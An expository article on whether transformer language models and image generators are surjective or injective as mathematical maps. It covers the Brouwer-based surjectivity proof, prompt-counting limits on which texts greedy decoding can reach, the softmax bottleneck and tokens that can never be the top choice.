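# Invertibility and Preimage Existence in Transformer Language Models and Other Generative Models

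## The question, and the maps it can be asked about

A generative model is a computer program, fitted to large amounts of data, that turns an input into new text, images or other output. A language model turns a piece of text, the prompt, into more text. An image generator usually turns random noise and a written description into a picture. Most current language models are transformers, in which a stack of layers repeatedly updates a list of numbers for each piece of the prompt.

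Mathematically, such a model is a map, a rule that assigns exactly one output to each input. Two standard questions about a map are whether it reaches every possible output and whether it always gives different inputs different outputs. If a model can produce every output, then some input leads to each harmful one, whatever safety training the developer applied. If different prompts always produce different numbers inside the model, then whoever stores those numbers may in effect be storing the prompt. Since 2025, several groups have proved theorems on these questions that seem to contradict each other but concern different inputs and outputs.

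### How a prompt becomes text

A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model's context window limits how many tokens it can accept at once, so the set of possible prompts is enormous but finite.

The model then looks up each token in a table and replaces it with its embedding, a vector of perhaps several thousand numbers. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) describes each layer as computing a new vector at every token position from the current token and the tokens before it. These vectors are the internal states. The model uses the vector at the last position, after the last layer, to predict the next token.

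To predict the next token, the model compares that vector with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. Each comparison gives a score called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates every logit and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives next-token probabilities that are positive and add up to one. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, write this step as softmax(U · LN(r)), where r is the last internal state, LN is a normalisation that rescales it, and U is the table of stored vectors.

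In autoregressive generation, the model picks a token, appends it to the prompt and runs again. It can pick at random, weighted by the probabilities, or always pick the most probable token, which is greedy decoding. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so with random picks any text can follow any prompt with some tiny probability. This property is called full support, and it makes it pointless to ask whether a text "has an input". *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) distinguishes full support from surjectivity and treats the trained model as deterministic. Greedy decoding makes a language model deterministic too, so each prompt has exactly one continuation.

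### Preimages, and two meanings of "invertible"

A map f sends each input in a set X to an output in a set Y. A preimage of an output y is an input x with f(x) = y. The image of f, also called its reachable set, is the set of outputs that have a preimage. The map is surjective, or onto, if its image is all of Y. It is injective, or one-to-one, if no two different inputs share an output. Two different inputs with the same output form a collision.

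Whether a map is injective or surjective depends on X and Y as much as on the rule. Squaring is not surjective onto the real numbers, since no real number squares to −4, but it is surjective onto the non-negative real numbers. It is injective on the positive numbers but not on all real numbers. Most of the apparent disagreement in this literature comes from different choices of X and Y.

The word "invertible" also causes some confusion, because papers use it in two senses. Jiang and Haghtalab use it for maps that are both injective and surjective. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) uses it for maps that are only injective. Mencattini and Nikolaou's slides, *Injective and Invertible LLMs*, explain this weaker sense by describing an injective function as "invertible on its image". In this sense, each vector that a prompt produces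 comes from exactly one prompt, but the definition doesn't cover vectors that no prompt produces.

For a given output, one can ask whether a preimage exists, whether it is unique, and whether anyone can find it. Every output has a preimage if the map is surjective, and no output has more than one if the map is injective. Finding a preimage is a computational problem, and knowing that one exists or is unique does not settle whether it can be solved. Jiang and Haghtalab state that their existence result gives no efficient way to find the input.

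A prompt can be unique and still be impractical to find. Mistral-7B, a small open model that Nikolaou and colleagues test, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token prompts. Someone who has only the last internal state, and knows only that a unique prompt produced it, cannot try them all. Someone who has the states at all ten positions can test one token at a time and needs at most 320,000 trials. The prompt is unique in both cases, but Nikolaou and colleagues give an algorithm for the easier one and leave efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work.

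### The maps in the literature

Most results concern one of five maps. "Discrete" means the items, such as prompts, are separate and can be listed. "Continuous" means each coordinate can be any real number.

| Map | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings to output vectors, in one pass | Continuous | Continuous |
| Prompts to internal states | Discrete | Continuous |
| Prompts to next-token probabilities | Discrete | Continuous |
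| Prompts to generated text, under greedy decoding | Discrete | Discrete |
| Noise to images | Continuous | Continuous |

The inputs in the top row are arbitrary vectors, the vast majority of which do not correspond to any token. Someone running the model on their own machine can bypass the lookup table and feed in such vectors directly, but someone typing into a chat window cannot. The bottom row covers image generators that turn a given array of noise into a picture through a fixed sequence of steps, with no further randomness.

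### A model with three tokens

A toy model small enough to check by hand shows how the answers come apart. Its vocabulary is a, b and c, its vectors have two coordinates, and its single layer applies the rule

g(x, y) = (x³ − x, y).

This map is onto when its domain is the whole plane, because x³ − x takes every real value as x varies and y is unchanged. For example, the input (3, 5) gives the output (24, 5), since 27 − 3 = 24. The map is not one-to-one on this domain, because the inputs (−1, 2), (0, 2) and (1, 2) all go to (0, 2).

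The inputs are now restricted to tokens, and the three tokens have the embeddings below. The model scores each candidate next token by the dot product of the state and that token's embedding, and it decodes greedily.

| Prompt | Embedding | Internal state | Scores for a, b, c | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 2) | (0, 2) | 4, 0, 2 | a |
| b | (2, 0) | (6, 0) | 6, 12, 0 | b |
| c | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 2, 0, 1 | a |

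The three internal states are all different, so the map from one-token prompts to states is one-to-one. It reaches only three points in the plane. The output (24, 5) still has the preimage (3, 5), but no token has that embedding.

This also answers a natural objection to the injectivity result. Activation functions and normalisation layers inside a transformer plainly merge different inputs, which is why the blog post *Language models are injective and hence invertible*, which takes its title from the paper, gives the immediate reaction as "this is nonsense". The map g also merges inputs, but only one of the three vectors it merges at (0, 2) is the embedding of a token. Merging vectors on the plane makes the map from prompts non-injective only if two prompts land in the same merged group.

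In the last column, prompts a and c both yield the token a, so the map from prompts to a one-token reply has a collision, and no one-token prompt yields c. The two prompts still give different probabilities (token a gets about 87 per cent after a and 67 per cent after c), but greedy decoding discards that difference. The model can produce c from the vector (−2, 0), which belongs to no token. That vector leads to the state (−6, 0), where c scores highest.

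### Why prompts cannot fill a continuous space

The same is true with a larger vocabulary and longer prompts. With three tokens and at most ten per prompt, there are 88,572 prompts and therefore at most 88,572 last-position states in the plane, which have zero total area because they are finitely many points.

Even with no limit on prompt length, the reachable states would have area zero. There would be infinitely many prompts, but they would still be countable, meaning they could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. We can draw a disc of area ½ around the state of prompt 1, a disc of area ¼ around the state of prompt 2, and keep halving. The discs cover every reachable state, and their total area is at most 1. If we start with discs a million times smaller, the total is at most a millionth. We can make the total as small as we like, so the area of the reachable states must be zero. The same argument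 works with volume in a space of thousands of dimensions.

Mishra and colleagues call everything outside this set of points a "hole". They study activation steering, in which an operator adds a chosen vector to the internal states while the model runs, and ask whether some prompt could have produced the shifted state. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) encounter the same obstacle using control theory. They define the reachable set of a dialogue as all the measured outputs that some sequence of user inputs can produce from a given opening prompt, and they observe that string inputs make this set countable even when the measurement is a continuous score. They call this the "discrete bottleneck", and it applies to image generators that take written prompts as well as to language models.

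The argument is sound but rather weak, because it rules out only exact hits. Near misses are often good enough in practice, so Cheng and colleagues relax the target. If the goal is a formality score of 0.3, for example, they accept anything within 0.05 of it. How close prompts can come to an arbitrary state is an empirical question that no counting argument can answer.

It also treats the coordinates as real numbers. Hu and colleagues note that actual models compute in finite precision, which makes the output space finite too. A vector of 4,096 entries at 16 bits each has 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible values, or roughly 10¹⁹⁷²⁸. Ten-token prompts can produce only a tiny fraction of these. But prompts from a 32,000-token vocabulary outnumber the possible values once they are longer than about 4,400 tokens, so some of them must share a last-position state. The theorems about real numbers are therefore idealisations,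 though very good ones for short prompts.

### What "almost always" means

Almost every theorem here carries the qualifier "almost always" or "almost surely". A model with two adjustable weights, w₁ and w₂, that maps an input x to (w₁ − w₂)x illustrates the qualifier. When the weights are equal, the model outputs zero for every input, so it is neither onto nor one-to-one. For all other weights it is both. The exceptions form a diagonal line in the plane of possible weights. The line contains infinitely many points but has no area, so a point chosen at random from the plane lands on it with probability zero.

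Real models have billions of weights instead of two, and the bad set is some thin, curved surface instead of a line, but the meaning is the same. Jiang and Haghtalab also allow an almost always surjective map to miss some outputs, provided that these too have zero volume. A design that fails this test can still be surjective for many settings of its weights, because failing means only that the exceptions take up some volume.

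The phrase is weaker than it may seem. It assumes that the weights come from something like a random draw, but an engineer who wants a collision can choose weights that produce one. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of assigning two tokens the same embedding. Weights can also be off the line but very close to it. If w₁ − w₂ is one millionth, the toy model reaches the output 1 only from the input 1,000,000, and Jiang and Haghtalab accept that some outputs of a real network may likewise need extremely large or atypical inputs. Finally, prompts occupy zero volume among all input vectors, so a statement can be true of almost all vectors and still fail for every prompt.

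### Why the two theorems do not make a bijection

Jiang and Haghtalab prove that a transformer of the usual kind, in a single pass, is almost always surjective as a map from sequences of arbitrary vectors to sequences of vectors. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that the map from prompts to internal states at the last position is almost surely injective, meaning that different prompts produce different states. Together, these results do not show that language models are bijective, with exactly one preimage for every output, because they concern different maps.

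The surjectivity and injectivity results cannot be combined because they concern maps with different domains. Jiang and Haghtalab state that their surjectivity theorems hold in embedding space and assume direct control over the input embedding. Nikolaou and colleagues describe their injective map as a "discrete-to-continuous map" and distinguish their result from results about functions on vectors. If the surjective map is restricted to prompts, it is no longer surjective, by the finite-prompts argument. If the injective map is extended to all vectors, the proof no longer applies, and Nikolaou and colleagues list transformer components that map different vectors to the same output. No map from prompts to the whole continuous space can be both injective and surjective, because the set of prompts is countable and the space is not.

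Neither theorem covers the text a user reads. Jiang and Haghtalab say that their results do not directly apply to prompt attacks on a model that generates token by token. The injectivity theorem applies only up to the internal state, and decoding can then turn two different states into the same word.

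## Proofs that one pass through a transformer can reach every vector

Jiang and Haghtalab prove that a single pass is surjective as a map from sequences of arbitrary input vectors to sequences of output vectors. They derive this from a theorem about one layer. The theorem's proof is short and uses almost nothing specific to transformers.

### The theorem for one layer

In the Pre-LayerNorm design, which is now standard, a layer normalises its input x, applies some function f to the result, and adds x back:

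g(x) = x + f(LN(x)).

Here x is a vector with d coordinates. Layer normalisation (LN) subtracts the mean of the coordinates from each one, divides by their standard deviation, then scales and shifts each coordinate by learned amounts. The function f can be attention, which mixes information between token positions, or a small feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that g is onto for every continuous f, meaning that for any vector y with d coordinates, some x gives g(x) = y.

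The proof turns the search for x into a search for a point that another map leaves in place.

1. Normalisation limits length. Before the learned multiplication and shift, LN(x) has length at most √d, however long x is. After them it still lies within some fixed ball.
2. A continuous function on a closed ball has a largest value. So f(LN(x)) is never longer than some number M.
3. We fix a target y. The equation g(x) = y is the same as x = y − f(LN(x)). We call the right-hand side F(x). Its length is at most ‖y‖ + M, so F sends the ball of radius R = ‖y‖ + M + 1 into itself.
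4. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives a point x* in that ball with F(x*) = x*. Then x* = y − f(LN(x*)), which means that g(x*) = y.

By Brouwer's theorem, every continuous map F from a solid ball into itself has at least one fixed point, meaning a point x where F(x) = x. In one dimension, the ball is an interval from −R to R. Since F maps the interval into itself, F(−R) ≥ −R and F(R) ≤ R. So F(x) − x is zero or positive at the left end and zero or negative at the right end, and because it is continuous, it must equal zero somewhere in the interval. The theorem also holds in any higher finite number of dimensions, but the proof is much harder, and the theorem gives no method for finding the fixed point.

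The proof does show that every preimage x* of y lies within distance M of y, since the two differ by f(LN(x*)). Jiang and Haghtalab also point out that the proof only requires LN to be continuous and have bounded outputs. The theorem therefore covers other normalisations with these properties, such as RMSNorm, which does not subtract the average.

### A case with one coordinate

A one-dimensional example shows how a layer can be onto without being one-to-one:

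g(x) = x − 3x/√(x² + 1).

The fraction x/√(x² + 1) represents the normalised input and lies between −1 and 1. The function f multiplies it by −3, so M = 3. For the target y = 1, the map in step 3 is F(x) = 1 + 3x/√(x² + 1), whose values lie between −2 and 4. F therefore maps the interval from −5 to 5 into itself and must have a fixed point.

Three inputs, near 3.91, −0.67 and −1.49, produce the output 1. For the second, −0.67/√(0.67² + 1) is about −0.557, multiplying by −3 gives 1.67, and adding −0.67 gives 1.00. All three inputs are within 3 of the output, as they must be. Every output between about −1.12 and 1.12 comes from three inputs, and every output outside that range comes from exactly one. The map is therefore onto, but the output 1 alone doesn't determine which of the three inputs produced it.

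We can look for a fixed point by applying F repeatedly. The iteration settles at 3.91 when it starts from 5 and at −1.49 when it starts from −5. It reaches the middle solution only if it starts there. In higher dimensions, the iteration may never settle.

As in the three-token model, such merging does not contradict the injectivity theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, which concerns only prompts.

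### Why the small constant matters

In practice, LN divides by √(variance + ε), where ε is a small positive number such as 0.00001. *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023) notes that every implementation known to its authors includes ε for numerical stability, although the original definition of layer normalisation does not. Jiang and Haghtalab omit ε to simplify the formulas and say this does not affect their proofs.

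The theorem is false without ε. In one dimension, x/√(x²) is the sign of x, which jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. Suppose f multiplies by 3, so that g(x) = x + 3 for positive x and x − 3 for negative x. Positive inputs then give outputs above 3 and negative inputs give outputs below −3, so no nonzero input reaches the values from −3 to 3. LayerNorm in higher dimensions has the same problem at vectors whose coordinates are all equal, where the standard deviation is zero. If f(z) = 3z, g moves every other vector to a point more than 3√d from the line of equal-coordinate vectors. No point within that distance can be reached, except perhaps points on the line itself.

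With ε, the jump becomes a steep but continuous slope. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that LayerNorm with ε is Lipschitz, and therefore continuous. Lipschitz means that the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) gives the same result for RMSNorm. So the theorem holds for the layers people use in practice.

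The example also shows that the guarantee can depend on a very small range of inputs. With ε = 0.00001, the map x + 3x/√(x² + ε) reaches every number, but all outputs between −2.9 and 2.9 come from inputs within 0.012 of zero. A model that never received inputs this close to zero would never produce those outputs in practice.

### From one layer to a whole transformer

A transformer processes n vectors at once, one for each token position. We can concatenate them into a single vector with nd coordinates. LN normalizes each position separately, so its combined output still stays within a fixed ball, and f can mix positions in any continuous way. The same proof therefore works, with Brouwer's theorem applied in nd dimensions.

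A stack of onto layers is also onto. Given a target output for the last layer, the theorem guarantees that some input to that layer produces it. That input becomes the target for the layer before, and the same step repeats down to the first layer. Each block of a GPT-style transformer consists of an attention layer and a feed-forward layer, both with Pre-LayerNorm, so the map from n input vectors to the n vectors that leave the last block is onto. Jiang and Haghtalab also apply the theorem to image generators and robot controllers, and they search numerically for inputs to the language model GPT-2 that produce given targets.

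They describe transformers as "almost always" surjective, but this map is surjective for every finite setting of the weights, because every step works for all of them. Even when all the weights are zero, each layer returns its input and is therefore surjective.

### The parts on their own

Removing the normalisation and the residual connection changes the results. Jiang and Haghtalab examine several components separately, each with arbitrary vectors or sequences of vectors as inputs.

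| Component | Outputs to reach | Onto? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | All sequences of vectors | Almost always |
| Softmax attention | All sequences of vectors | Not almost always |
| Two-layer ReLU or GeLU network | All vectors | Not almost always |
| GeLU network with Post-LayerNorm | All vectors | Never |
| GeLU network with Post-LayerNorm | Normalised vectors only | Almost always, if ε = 0 |

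**Linear attention.** Attention computes the output at each position as a weighted sum of vectors from that position and earlier ones. The usual kind passes the weights through softmax, while linear attention uses the raw scores. In the version that Jiang and Haghtalab study, called Retention, the first output is b₁ = (a₁ᵀKᵀQa₁)Va₁, where a₁ is the first input and K, Q and V are learned matrices. With one coordinate this is a constant times a₁³, and every real number has a cube root. Once we have a₁ we can look for a₂, and so on. After a change of coordinates, each later step requires a solution x of

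b = Mx + (xᵀNx)x,

where b is the target, N depends on the weights and M also depends on the inputs already chosen.

The Brouwer degree shows that a solution exists. It counts the solutions inside a ball, each as +1 or −1 according to whether the map preserves or reverses orientation nearby. The total stays the same as we move the target, provided that no solution crosses the edge of the ball. For almost all matrices the right-hand side grows without limit as x does, so a large enough ball prevents any crossing. We can then move the target from b to zero and count the solutions there. One solution is x = 0, which counts as +1 or −1. Any other solution x has a partner −x, because the right-hand side changes sign when x does, and both have the same sign in the count. The total is therefore odd, so it is not zero, and b must have a solution. A more general lemma handles cases where some solution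 can't be assigned +1 or −1.

The published proof seems to have a gap for positions near the start of a sequence. M is a sum with one term for each earlier position, so at the second position all its outputs lie on one line. When d is above 2, Jiang and Haghtalab treat this case as negligible in their count of exceptional matrices, although it always occurs at that position. Looking for x only in the space spanned by b and the outputs of M can close the gap. On that space, the rank of M is typically one below full, a case their count covers.

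In softmax attention, a large input can fail to produce a large output, because the attention weight on it may shrink as it grows. For example, take one coordinate with V = 1 and KᵀQ = −1. The first output equals the first input, so a first output of 0 requires a first input of 0. If the second input is t, the second output is then t/(1 + exp(t²)), which never exceeds 0.28, so no input gives the outputs (0, 1). Jiang and Haghtalab show that such failures occur for a positive volume of model weights and that, for those weights, a positive volume of outputs is unreachable. Other weights may still give an onto map.

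**ReLU and GeLU networks.** A two-layer ReLU network computes W₂·ReLU(W₁x + λ₁) + λ₂, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If all the weights in the first row of W₂ are positive, the first output coordinate is a sum of non-negative terms plus a constant, so it never falls below that constant. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x|, which is never negative. The weights in that row stay positive under small changes, so the set of weights for which the network cannot reach every vector has positive volume. GeLU, a smooth variant of ReLU, dips to about −0.17, so the first coordinate still has a lower bound, though a smaller one.

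A set of parameters can have positive volume and still be extremely small. In a network with 16,000 hidden units and random weight signs, the chance that all the weights leading to a given output coordinate share a sign is below one in 10⁴⁸⁰⁰. The counterexample rules out "almost always", but it is not evidence that a trained network of that size cannot reach some vectors.

These failures do not carry over to a layer with Pre-LayerNorm. For example, |z| is never negative, but x + |x|/√(x² + 1) takes every real value, because x is unbounded in both directions and the fraction stays between 0 and 1.

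**Post-LayerNorm.** The original transformer normalised after the addition, computing LN(x + f(x)). Ignoring ε and the learned scale and shift, every output has length √d and coordinates that average zero. With three coordinates, these outputs form a circle. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that if f is a GeLU network with no bias terms and layers of equal width, LN(x + f(x)) almost always reaches this whole set. For x near zero, x + f(x) covers a small ball around zero. Scaling a vector does not change its normalised version, so normalising the vectors in this ball produces every vector in the set.

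This scaling step also depends on leaving out ε. With ε, short vectors stay short after normalisation, and all outputs fall strictly inside the sphere. Stacking blocks faces a further obstacle because the proof assumes arbitrary input vectors, but the second block receives only normalised ones. Jiang and Haghtalab leave this problem to future work.

### From vectors to tokens

A model with full support may not be onto. For example, a model could ignore its prompt and always give "yes" a probability of 90 per cent and "no" 10 per cent. Random sampling could then produce any sequence of the two words, but greedy decoding would choose "yes" every time, whatever the prompt.

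Jiang and Haghtalab argue that an onto map also gives control over which token greedy decoding picks, at least for many tokens. Let hᵢ be the stored vector for token i, and suppose the model scores each token by the dot product of its vector with the output of the last block. Since the network is onto, some input makes that output equal to λhᵢ for any number λ. Token i then has score λ(hᵢ·hᵢ), and every other token j has score λ(hᵢ·hⱼ). If hᵢ·hᵢ is larger than hᵢ·hⱼ for every other token, the gaps grow as λ increases, and the probability of token i approaches one.

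So the condition is that the token's vector has a larger dot product with itself than with any other token's vector. It fails for token c in the earlier three-token model. The vector for c, (0, 1), has a dot product of 1 with itself but 2 with the vector for a, (1, 2). A state far in the direction of c therefore produces a. But the state (−6, 0) still produces c, so the condition, though sufficient, is not necessary.

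Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) use a more exact condition in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*. When the scores have no bias term, a token can never be the greedy choice if its vector lies strictly inside the convex hull of the others (the smallest convex shape that contains them). They found no such token in seven language models, including GPT-2, but found some, mostly rare fragments, in 13 of 143 translation models. Their search starts from the token's own vector, the same direction that Jiang and Haghtalab use. For the language models, the search needed fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average, so that direction usually works at once or after about one correction.

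A more serious problem for the scaling argument is that most models normalise the last block's output before computing the scores. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) state in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* that virtually all widely used language models do this. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes a final LayerNorm in the Pythia models and a final RMSNorm in Llama and Qwen. Normalisation discards the vector's length. *Traveling Words* (2023) explains that, for LayerNorm without learned parameters, only the vector's position on a sphere then affects the probabilities. Multiplying the last block's output by a large λ therefore has almost no effect on the probabilities.

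In the three-token model, token a has a probability of about 91 per cent at the state (1, 2) and is practically certain at (10, 20). If we add an RMSNorm without learned weights, its probability is about 77 per cent at both states and at every larger multiple, so scaling can no longer bring it close to one.

Part of the claim still holds, though, because greedy decoding depends only on which token has the highest score. RMSNorm usually multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. If none of these weights is zero and no shift is added, we can choose the last block's output to be hᵢ with each coordinate divided by its weight. The normalised vector then points in the direction of hᵢ, and token i has the highest score under the same condition as before.

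A final LayerNorm is harder to analyze. It subtracts the mean of the coordinates, and its learned shift adds a fixed amount to each token's score, which scaling the input cannot outweigh. Grivas and colleagues describe a similar effect when the scores include a bias term, where the network's outputs can be too small to reach the region in which a token scores highest. Their search allowed any vector within a large box, so it doesn't show which tokens a model with a final LayerNorm can choose. Each such model would need a separate check.

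The final normalisation also means the map from input vectors to scores is not onto. Finlayson and colleagues show that the scores lie on a high-dimensional ellipsoid, or just inside it once ε is included. For a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, this ellipsoid has at most 8,192 dimensions in a 128,256-dimensional space of scores. The surjectivity theorem applies only to the vectors that leave the last block, before the final normalisation.

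### What follows for a trained model

The Pre-LayerNorm theorem holds for all finite weights, so no training method can make it false while the architecture stays the same. It also holds for a model with random weights, so it cannot be used to judge what training has achieved. Jiang and Haghtalab remark that the identity function is surjective too. Their assumption that training resembles a random draw matters only for components such as linear attention, which are not surjective for some weights.

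The theorem also assumes exact real numbers, which computers can only approximate. In *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) study a transformer that cannot distinguish inputs closer than some precision δ and whose vectors stay within a radius r. They prove that it can distinguish at most (1 + 2r/δ)^(dm) inputs of m vectors of dimension d, even if the vectors don't have to be token embeddings. It can therefore produce only finitely many outputs from these inputs, so on a real computer the most we can hope for is an input whose output is close to the target.

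The assumption that someone can freely choose every input vector is stronger than necessary. If a developer fixes the first few vectors, the same proof still applies to the rest, because earlier positions in a language model do not depend on later ones.

If the last input vector is fixed, the output at that position cannot reach every vector. Each layer moves the vector at a given position by at most that layer's bound M, so the whole stack moves it by at most the sum of these bounds. Chat systems usually add a fixed marker after the user's text, and the model computes the first token of its reply from the vector at that marker. Even if someone could set the user's part of the input to arbitrary vectors, that final vector would stay within a fixed distance of the marker's embedding.

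## Proofs that a text-generating model cannot reach every output

The surjectivity theorem covers a single pass, but a text generator runs many passes and adds its output to the input each time. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that two passes are enough to break surjectivity if the model feeds back its raw output vectors. For ordinary text, counting the prompts shows that most long strings have no preimage.

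### Feeding back output vectors

The first result concerns a map from n arbitrary input vectors to a pair of output vectors (b₁, b₂). The model computes b₁ at position n, appends it unchanged to the input, and runs again to compute b₂ at position n + 1. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that no choice of finite weights or prompt length makes this map onto.

The proof uses the fact that a stack of layers can move the vector at any position by at most a fixed distance C. C does not depend on the length of the prompt, because attention adds an average of vectors with bounded norm. In the second pass, the input at position n + 1 is b₁, so ‖b₂ − b₁‖ ≤ C.

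A pair (0, y) with y longer than C therefore has no preimage. Most other pairs have none either, for the same reason. Among pairs (b₁, b₂) where both vectors lie in a 1,000-dimensional ball of radius 2C, the reachable values of b₂ for any given b₁ fill at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of the ball, about one part in 10³⁰¹.

The argument holds even with a thousand free input vectors, which have far more coordinates than the two outputs, because the input at position n + 1 is not free. It would no longer apply if someone could insert a vector of their choice between the two outputs.

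An ordinary language model uses b₁ to pick a token and feeds back that token's embedding rather than b₁ itself, so b₂ must lie within C of the embedding. This constraint probably rules out no next token. In most models the greedy choice depends almost entirely on the direction of b₂, because the final normalisation discards its length. If C is larger than the length of the embedding, the ball of radius C around the embedding contains the origin, and therefore vectors in every direction. C is likely to be that large, because it adds up the worst cases of every layer.

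The theorem therefore applies to models that feed back continuous vectors and leaves the question open for text. Jiang and Haghtalab cite the theorem when they call the limits of their surjectivity results "arguably reassuring" about prompt attacks, but that reassurance doesn't extend to models that feed back tokens.

### Counting prompts and texts

Under greedy decoding, each prompt produces exactly one text, so N prompts can reach at most N texts. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of at most ten tokens and about 50,000 times as many texts of eleven tokens. At most about one in 50,000 of these texts therefore has a preimage among the prompts. For twelve-token texts, the limit is about one in 2.5 billion. These limits hold for any weights, and the reachable fraction is smaller if some prompts share an output.

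Longer prompts reach more texts, but GPT-2 has a context window of 1,024 tokens, which the prompt and the output share.

| Output length | Longest prompt | Largest possible share of outputs with a preimage |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 512 | All |
| 513 | 511 | One in 2.5 billion |
| 520 | 504 | One in 10⁷⁵ |
| 600 | 424 | One in 10⁸²⁷ |

Most strings longer than about half the window therefore have no preimage. If a developer adds fixed instructions to every prompt, they use up part of the window and lower this threshold.

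Random sampling avoids the argument only in that full support gives every text some probability. Meyer and colleagues point out that a text that greedy decoding cannot reach never has a probability above one half. If it did, each of its tokens would have a probability above one half given the previous ones, and greedy decoding would pick them all. The counting argument also applies to lower probabilities. A prompt can give at most 100 texts a probability of 1 per cent or more, so prompts of up to ten tokens can give that probability to at most about one in 500 of the eleven-token texts.

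The count does not show which texts are unreachable, and nearly all strings of tokens are gibberish. Suppose, for illustration, that a sensible text has about 50 plausible choices for each token. About 5 × 10¹⁸ eleven-token texts would then be sensible, far fewer than the 10⁴⁷ short prompts. In the 1,024-token window, the count would not rule out any sensible text until the output was about 750 tokens long. Below that length, a model could in principle miss only gibberish. The count is also consistent with a model repeating a given text on request, because the prompt contains the text and is longer than the output.

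### Prompts made of arbitrary vectors

A simple count of prompts does not work if someone can feed in arbitrary vectors, because there are infinitely many of them. Meyer and colleagues use their limit on how many inputs a finite-precision transformer can distinguish. It implies that m free vectors cannot reach every text of n tokens once

n > m · d · ln(1 + 2r/δ) / ln|V|,

where d is the number of coordinates, r the largest length of a vector, δ the precision and |V| the size of the vocabulary. With d = 1,024, 2r/δ = 1,000 and GPT-2's vocabulary, each free vector could account for up to about 650 output tokens. By the simple count, each token of a text prompt can account for only about one.

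Meyer and colleagues optimised vectors on seven models and found that the longest texts they could usually produce grew in proportion to m, but about 5 to 11 times more slowly than their most refined bound allows. The bound may be too loose, or the search may have missed vectors that work. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Meyer and colleagues also derive a limit that holds for prompts of any length. It requires the stronger assumption that the model cannot distinguish two prompts whose vectors have sufficiently similar distributions. Under this assumption, changing one token in a long enough prompt would have no effect. They acknowledge that the assumption is not trivial, offer a weaker replacement, and leave tests of the bound to future work.

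The resulting limit is too large to matter in practice. With 1,000 coordinates and r = 10δ, it rules out no text shorter than 10¹³⁰⁰ tokens. It therefore cannot explain the failures Meyer and colleagues use to illustrate it, in which models learned to copy strings of up to 50 tokens but failed abruptly on longer ones.

### Limits on the probabilities

The output layer maps the last internal state, which has d coordinates, to one probability for each token in the vocabulary. Even if the state could be chosen freely, some sets of probabilities would be impossible to obtain.

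Suppose the state is a single number h, and the stored vectors for tokens a, b and c are the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The scores are 0, h and 2h, so the probabilities are proportional to 1, eʰ and e²ʰ, and the square of b's probability always equals the product of the other two. This model cannot give a and c 45 per cent each and b 10 per cent, because if a and c are equally likely, all three tokens must have a probability of one third.

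A state with d coordinates allows more freedom, but usually far less than the vocabulary would require. A table of the model's log-probabilities, with one row for each prompt and one column for each token, has a rank (the number of linearly independent rows) of at most d + 1. The d coordinates account for d of these, and the constant that softmax subtracts from each row accounts for one more. Yang and colleagues named this limit the softmax bottleneck in 2018. *MultiHashFormer* (2026) explains that if the same table for the real language has a higher rank, no choice of states and token vectors reproduces it exactly.

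The bottleneck created by the output layer's limited dimension seems to have little practical effect. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) proves that an output layer needs at least 2k dimensions to come arbitrarily close to splitting the probability evenly among any k tokens, and that 2k dimensions suffice if the token vectors are suitable. With such vectors, 4,096 dimensions would be enough for any set of 2,048 tokens. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) finds that scores confined to 2,560 dimensions could match a sample of actual word frequencies much more closely than even the largest trained models in the comparison did. The bottleneck therefore explains little of those models' error.

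Nearly all exact sets of probabilities have no preimage, but this does not limit the text that greedy decoding can produce. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) shows that the limit on rank does not restrict which token can have the highest score. Even with two coordinates, the vectors for all 50,257 tokens could be placed around a circle, and each token would score highest when the state pointed towards its vector. A token can become unreachable only because of how the vectors are arranged.

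### Tokens that can never come first

Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020), in *Stolen Probability*, prove that a token inside the convex hull of the others can never score higher than all of them, which is the condition Grivas and colleagues use. For example, suppose four tokens sit at the corners of a square, A = (1, 1), B = (−1, 1), C = (−1, −1) and D = (1, −1), and a fifth token, E, sits inside it at (½, 0). At the state (x, y), the highest score among the corners is |x| + |y|, and the score of E is x/2. The highest corner score is larger at every state except (0, 0), where all five tokens tie.

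Any vector inside the hull is a weighted average of the corners. Here, E = ⅜A + ⅜D + ⅛B + ⅛C. The vector's score is the same weighted average of the corners' scores, so it cannot exceed the highest corner score.

Random sampling can still pick E. Its probability peaks at about 22 per cent, near the state (0.55, 0), where A and D have 29 per cent each. The probability of a reply of ten E's in a row is therefore at most about three in ten million. No token inside the hull can have a probability above 50 per cent, because some other token is always at least as likely.

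If we move E to (1.2, 0), it lies outside the square and has the highest score for every state (x, y) where |y| is less than x/5. These states form a wedge that covers about 6 per cent of all directions. Greedy decoding can then produce E, but only if some prompt leads to a state in that wedge.

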